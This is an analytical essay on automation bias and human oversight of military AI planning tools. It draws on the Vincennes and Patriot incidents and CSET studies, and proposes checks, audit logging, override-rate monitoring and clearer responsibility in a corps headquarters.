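The consoles showed the correct altitude, but the large screen that the captain used could not display altitude in real time. His air-warfare adviser passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console directly in front of him. The adviser later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." A medical team suggested that people who are certain an attack is under way may reject data that does not fit that belief.

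The captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, and a less experienced officer had taken over that officer's old post. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that this in effect removed a double check on the reports, but that the captain could not reasonably have foreseen it.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) treat the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft. In the official record, however, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It supplied accurate data, and people had to work out the type from it.

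It is also doubtful that the crew distrusted Aegis, because the investigation doesn't describe anyone who saw the correct altitude and refused to believe it. The adviser trusted his colleagues and didn't look at the altitude himself. A headquarters is prone to the same mistake, because its commander usually hears a summary of another summary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly.

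### Army habits and Navy habits

Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services ran these similar systems.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Prefers decisions by sailors |
| Identifying a track | By hand, or in one automatic mode | By hand, or with three automatic functions that the crew can switch on separately |
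| Firing | By an operator, or automatically unless someone stops it | The same |
| Training | Criticised as "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty |

They conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its doctrine and training. The Patriot case supports this well, because the inquiry into the Tornado's loss independently named firing doctrine and training among the causes. Hawley adds that the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War that it cut crews' training and experience, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

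The Navy half of the comparison is weaker. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned. Under its instructions, sailors who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply are to assume that the contact is an enemy, which leaves little room for careful human judgement. The comparison also gives no accident rates, so it cannot show which service's approach was safer.

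Like a weapon crew, a targeting cell with a queue of proposals has little time, a screen full of symbols and a standing order about what to do by default. Planners usually have hours and can send someone to check details such as the state of a bridge. But a Patriot unit soon learns that it has hit a friendly aircraft, whereas planners may never learn that their plan was worse than it needed to be. Accidents involving weapon crews are therefore good evidence that default settings, ambiguous orders and staffing changes can make a human check fail, but they don't show how often this will happen in a planning staff.

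### Three groups of questions about a tool

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), from the same centre, covers tools that help commanders coordinate units, supplies and artillery. It groups the questions a commander should ask under scope, data and human-machine interaction.

Questions of scope concern what the tool is for and whether current conditions resemble those in its training data. In Pfaff's terms, a column's crossing time is a puzzle, while the enemy's choice of ford is a mystery. A tool that answers both in the same confident format hides this difference. Flexible tools such as chatbots add another problem because staff can use them for tasks that nobody has considered.

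The data may be poor, skewed or scarce. If drones fly over the northern ford every day and over the southern one once a week, the tool will find more vehicles in the north even if just as many use the southern one. Data about war is also scarce. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Militaries still use such models to structure decisions and challenge assumptions, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the results as a forecast.

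A commander answering the questions on human-machine interaction considers the tool and its users as one system. These questions cover the individual biases described earlier and those of the organisation, which may rush a decision or assign too few people to it because the tool seems easy to use.

The framework would have revealed that the bridge data in the corps' planning tool was a month old. It sets no limit on the age of data, so the commander still has to decide what orders to give based on the answers.

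### Five proposals and what supports them

The same study recommends five measures. Its summary cites no trial of any of them, but armed forces already do similar things.

| Proposal | Closest existing practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders set the time, place and conditions of use | Patriot units' launcher orders | The order failed in the F-18 case |
| Operators qualify, with examinations for lethal work | Patriot crews certify before joining the rota | Certified crews still trusted the system too much |
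| Units certify regularly | Operational tests of new Patriot software | The tests still reveal similar errors |
| Each unit has a responsible AI officer | Britain has one in each major defence organisation, though not in each unit | No measured effect on errors |
| Units record incidents and harms | The services report accidents; Australia requires reviews after AI incidents | No measured effect for decision-support tools |

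Patriot's history is evidence against relying on certification, which looks the most solid of the five. Hawley reports that training before 2003 focused on certifying crews and came to measure success by whether they carried out drills correctly. Such a certificate shows that an operator can follow the procedure in ordinary conditions. An examination for a targeting officer should include cases in which the procedure leads to the wrong answer. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that crews in operational tests still made similar errors when events departed from the script.

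A responsible AI officer could usefully collect reports of errors, but only if the officer has enough standing to be heard. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because of a faulty accounting system. There was ample evidence against the software, yet people found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves. If an AI officer reports to the official who bought the tool, complaints about the tool may go no further than that official.

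### Rules for one planning tool

The corps could turn these ideas into a short standing order for its river-crossing tool. The version below is an untested proposal, and its limits are only examples.

Oversight inside a headquarters begins with naming the permitted uses of AI tools, because nobody can choose the right check for a task that hasn't been named. The checks become stricter as the consequences of an error grow.

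| Use | If the output is wrong | Check before anyone acts on it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable for supply lorries on roads driven yesterday | A few lost hours | The planner reads it through | The planner |
| Fuel for a brigade's march | Units stop short | A second officer works out the figure without seeing the tool's | Head of logistics |
| Tank route across a bridge | The crossing fails | An engineer enters the load limit and the survey date; a patrol looks if the survey is over a week old | Chief of staff |
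| Choice of targets | Civilians may die | Not permitted with this tool | Nobody |

The second officer must work out a figure before seeing the tool's, because a check that starts from the answer can fail as the IFF query in Kuwait did. The engineer checking the bridge must use a source that the tool did not use.

The software keeps a record of each output before anyone edits it, with the model version and the age of the data. The officer adds the decision, the source consulted and a reason of a few words. Accepting an output should take as much writing as rejecting it, or busy officers will learn to accept outputs by default. The record also includes errors caught in time. Patriot's close calls in 1991 were warnings of this kind, but the Army did not act on them.

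Each month, someone outside the section rechecks a random sample of accepted outputs and all the rejected ones. The responsible AI officer keeps a separate list of events the tool missed, such as bulldozers that a patrol found, because these don't appear in the output log.

**Suspension.** Any section head may stop a use at once, but only the authority that approved it may restore it. The order specifies the trigger, for example one wrong bridge route that got past its check, or a data feed more than a week late. A suspension should stop only the affected use. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile can arrive before permission does. Luckily, no more missiles came. A planning staff that lost its fuel calculator because of a bridge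 error would be in less danger, but would still lose a useful tool.

When staff suspend a tool because its output is faulty, they have to find the plans that already contain that output, which is one reason to keep a record of where it was used. They should rehearse both the suspension and the restart, because a phrase such as "bring the tool back up" could mean either that planners may test the tool or that its routes go directly into the next order.

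Updating a tool's model suspends its approval until technical staff have rerun the known test cases and users have practised on the new version's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 Max as a warning. Boeing added flight-control software without telling pilots enough about it, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators found that pilots had not reacted to the software's malfunction as Boeing's hazard assessment assumed they would. A headquarters makes a similar assumption if it expects planners to notice a new model's mistakes, and it could test this in an exercise before the model enters use.

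### Why a low override rate proves nothing

A commander who sees that planners override only 4 per cent of the tool's outputs cannot tell from that figure alone whether the tool is good or the planners have stopped checking. Three sections could each override 40 of 1,000 yes-or-no outputs and get very different results.

| | Wrong outputs from the tool | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Final answers right |
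|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Section B | 200 | 20 | 20 | 800 |
| Section C | 40 | 0 | 40 | 920 |

Section A has a good tool and excellent planners. Section B has a poor tool, but its staff hardly notice that it is poor. Section C has a tool as good as Section A's, but its staff make things worse every time they override it.

The monthly recheck distinguishes the three sections. Among 60 randomly chosen accepted outputs from each, the checker would find no errors in Section A, about 11 in Section B and two or three in Section C. Rechecking the 40 overrides would show that all of Section C's were mistakes. Even if a sample of 60 contains no errors, the true error rate among accepted outputs could be as high as about 5 per cent, or 48 of the 960. The staff should therefore recheck every accepted output for bridge routes, where one error may be fatal.

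A change in the override rate is more informative than its level, but the monitor still needs to find out what caused it. If overrides fall from 10 to 4 per cent the week after a new commander demands faster plans, while the model and the work stay the same, the monitor should ask the planners what they have stopped doing. Setting a target for overrides would make even changes in the rate uninformative, because planners can meet it by rejecting outputs at random.

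### Who answers for a mistake

After the Vincennes incident, General Crist issued a mild letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for failing to confirm his information. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe doubted this, since an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. He argued that a crew in combat cannot double-check all its data, and the secretary of defense had the censure withdrawn. In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

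In both disputes, it matters what each person could know and control at the time. The same applies to the people around a planning tool.

| | Can know | Can control |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Whether the staff has the time and people for its checks; the results of monitoring | Permitted uses, pace, staffing and suspension |
| Staff officer | The output, the sources within reach and local facts | Whether to accept, reject or refer it upwards |
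| Approving authority | Test results and known limits | Conditions of approval, and its withdrawal |
| Supplier | How the tool works, what has changed, faults that other customers report | Design, displays and notice of updates |

An officer who had ten minutes to read the engineers' report should answer for not reading it. If the commander allowed only 30 seconds, most of the responsibility moves to the commander. But the commander depends on what the authority and the supplier disclose. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on, which is one way to reduce this dependence. A commander who has seen the tool fail, for example by routing tanks over a missing bridge, will set different limits from one who has seen only the sales demonstration.

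Suppliers may bear more responsibility than military inquiries usually assign them. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only in final testing, too late to change the basic design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further, arguing that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service and calling for certification before the contract. The Patriot missile system supports that view, because its automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. But the Army changed its procedures and training after 2003 without waiting for a new system, so "largely fixed" is too strong.

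Shared decisions can weaken personal responsibility. Each person on the Vincennes could truthfully say that someone else had supplied the information or made the final decision. An AI tool adds another contributor to blame, one that cannot be punished or feel shame. Requiring another signature does not solve the problem, since the two-person crews in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment followed incorrect automated advice as often as people working alone.

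Sharing responsibility need not weaken it if each person is fully responsible for a different task. The engineer answers for the bridge's load limit and the planner for whether the route suits the mission, so neither can excuse an omission by pointing to the other. Responsibility weakens when five people review the same plan and none of them is required to check the bridge. The standing order should therefore name the person responsible for each check. It should also let that person refuse when the time or the source is missing, because otherwise they could be blamed for a check they were unable to do properly.

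In some accidents, nobody deserves much blame. The Patriot crew in Kuwait that shot down a Tornado followed its rules, and the Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed. The inquiry made recommendations on IFF checks, cockpit warnings and airspace coordination. A headquarters that looks only for someone to blame may miss fixes like these, and people who expect punishment are less likely to report the next close call.

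### Smaller staffs

If software can merge reports and draft plans, a headquarters may need fewer people for this work. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that armies are still structured much as they were after the Napoleonic Wars, with too many people on tasks that technology does better. Balis and O'Neill want defence ministries to rethink the size, location and composition of headquarters. The essay in War on the Rocks more specifically proposes cutting the staff who produce information and keeping those who coordinate it, challenge it and answer for it.

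The strongest reason to make a headquarters smaller is survival. Drones can find a large command post by its many vehicles and radios. A smaller one can move and spread out, and fewer people die if a missile hits it. Coordination also takes less time when there are fewer sections to consult. These are serious advantages for a corps within range of enemy rockets, and a large staff kept to catch errors can't do that if the enemy destroys it on the first day.

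The weak point is the division between producing information and challenging it, because officers learn to challenge information by producing it. A captain who assembles the fuel estimate every morning, for example, learns that a certain brigade always under-reports its stocks. If software takes over the estimate, the headquarters keeps today's experienced officers but loses the job that would have trained their successors, and the damage may take ten years to show.

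Reorganisation can remove a check that does not appear on the organisation chart, as it did on the USS Vincennes. Before abolishing a post, a headquarters could search its error records and count the mistakes that the post's holder caught, including mistakes outside that person's official duties.

Spare officers who can plan without the AI tool matter most in a crisis. If each of four staff sections needs at least one such officer, and each officer has a 20 per cent chance of being wounded, absent or asleep, then having three in every section gives a 97 per cent chance that all four sections can function. The chance falls to 85 per cent with two per section and 41 per cent with one. These figures assume that the losses are independent, but a missile strike on the command tent could remove several officers at once, so the spare officers should not all be in the same place.

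Dependence on the tool also makes a staff easier to deceive. War on the Rocks points out that an adversary can feed the tool decoys and false signals without touching its software, and a staff that has cut too many analysts may simply process the false picture faster. The Army's history with Patriot is another reason for caution. After a war in which the system seemed to do well, the Army reduced crews' experience and training, and the faults emerged in the next war. The planning trial at Nellis was a much smaller success than Patriot's apparent success in that first war, so it is a weaker basis for cutting staff or training.

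The essay proposes a pilot headquarters, which is better than cutting posts across the army at once. But a pilot with only one small, AI-supported staff would not show whether its results came from the tool or from the cuts. Four staffs could plan the same river crossing, two at full size and two reduced, and one of each size would have the tool. The exercise directors would plant errors in the data, remove a section head and then switch off the network for a day.

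Observers would record how long each staff took to issue an order, how many errors reached the commander and how well the staff worked without the tool. The results of one run with four staffs would depend more on the particular people than on the design, so the staffs would have to repeat it with new scenarios and exchange roles. Until the results are in, the army should keep the posts open, because training an experienced planner to fill a restored post would take years.
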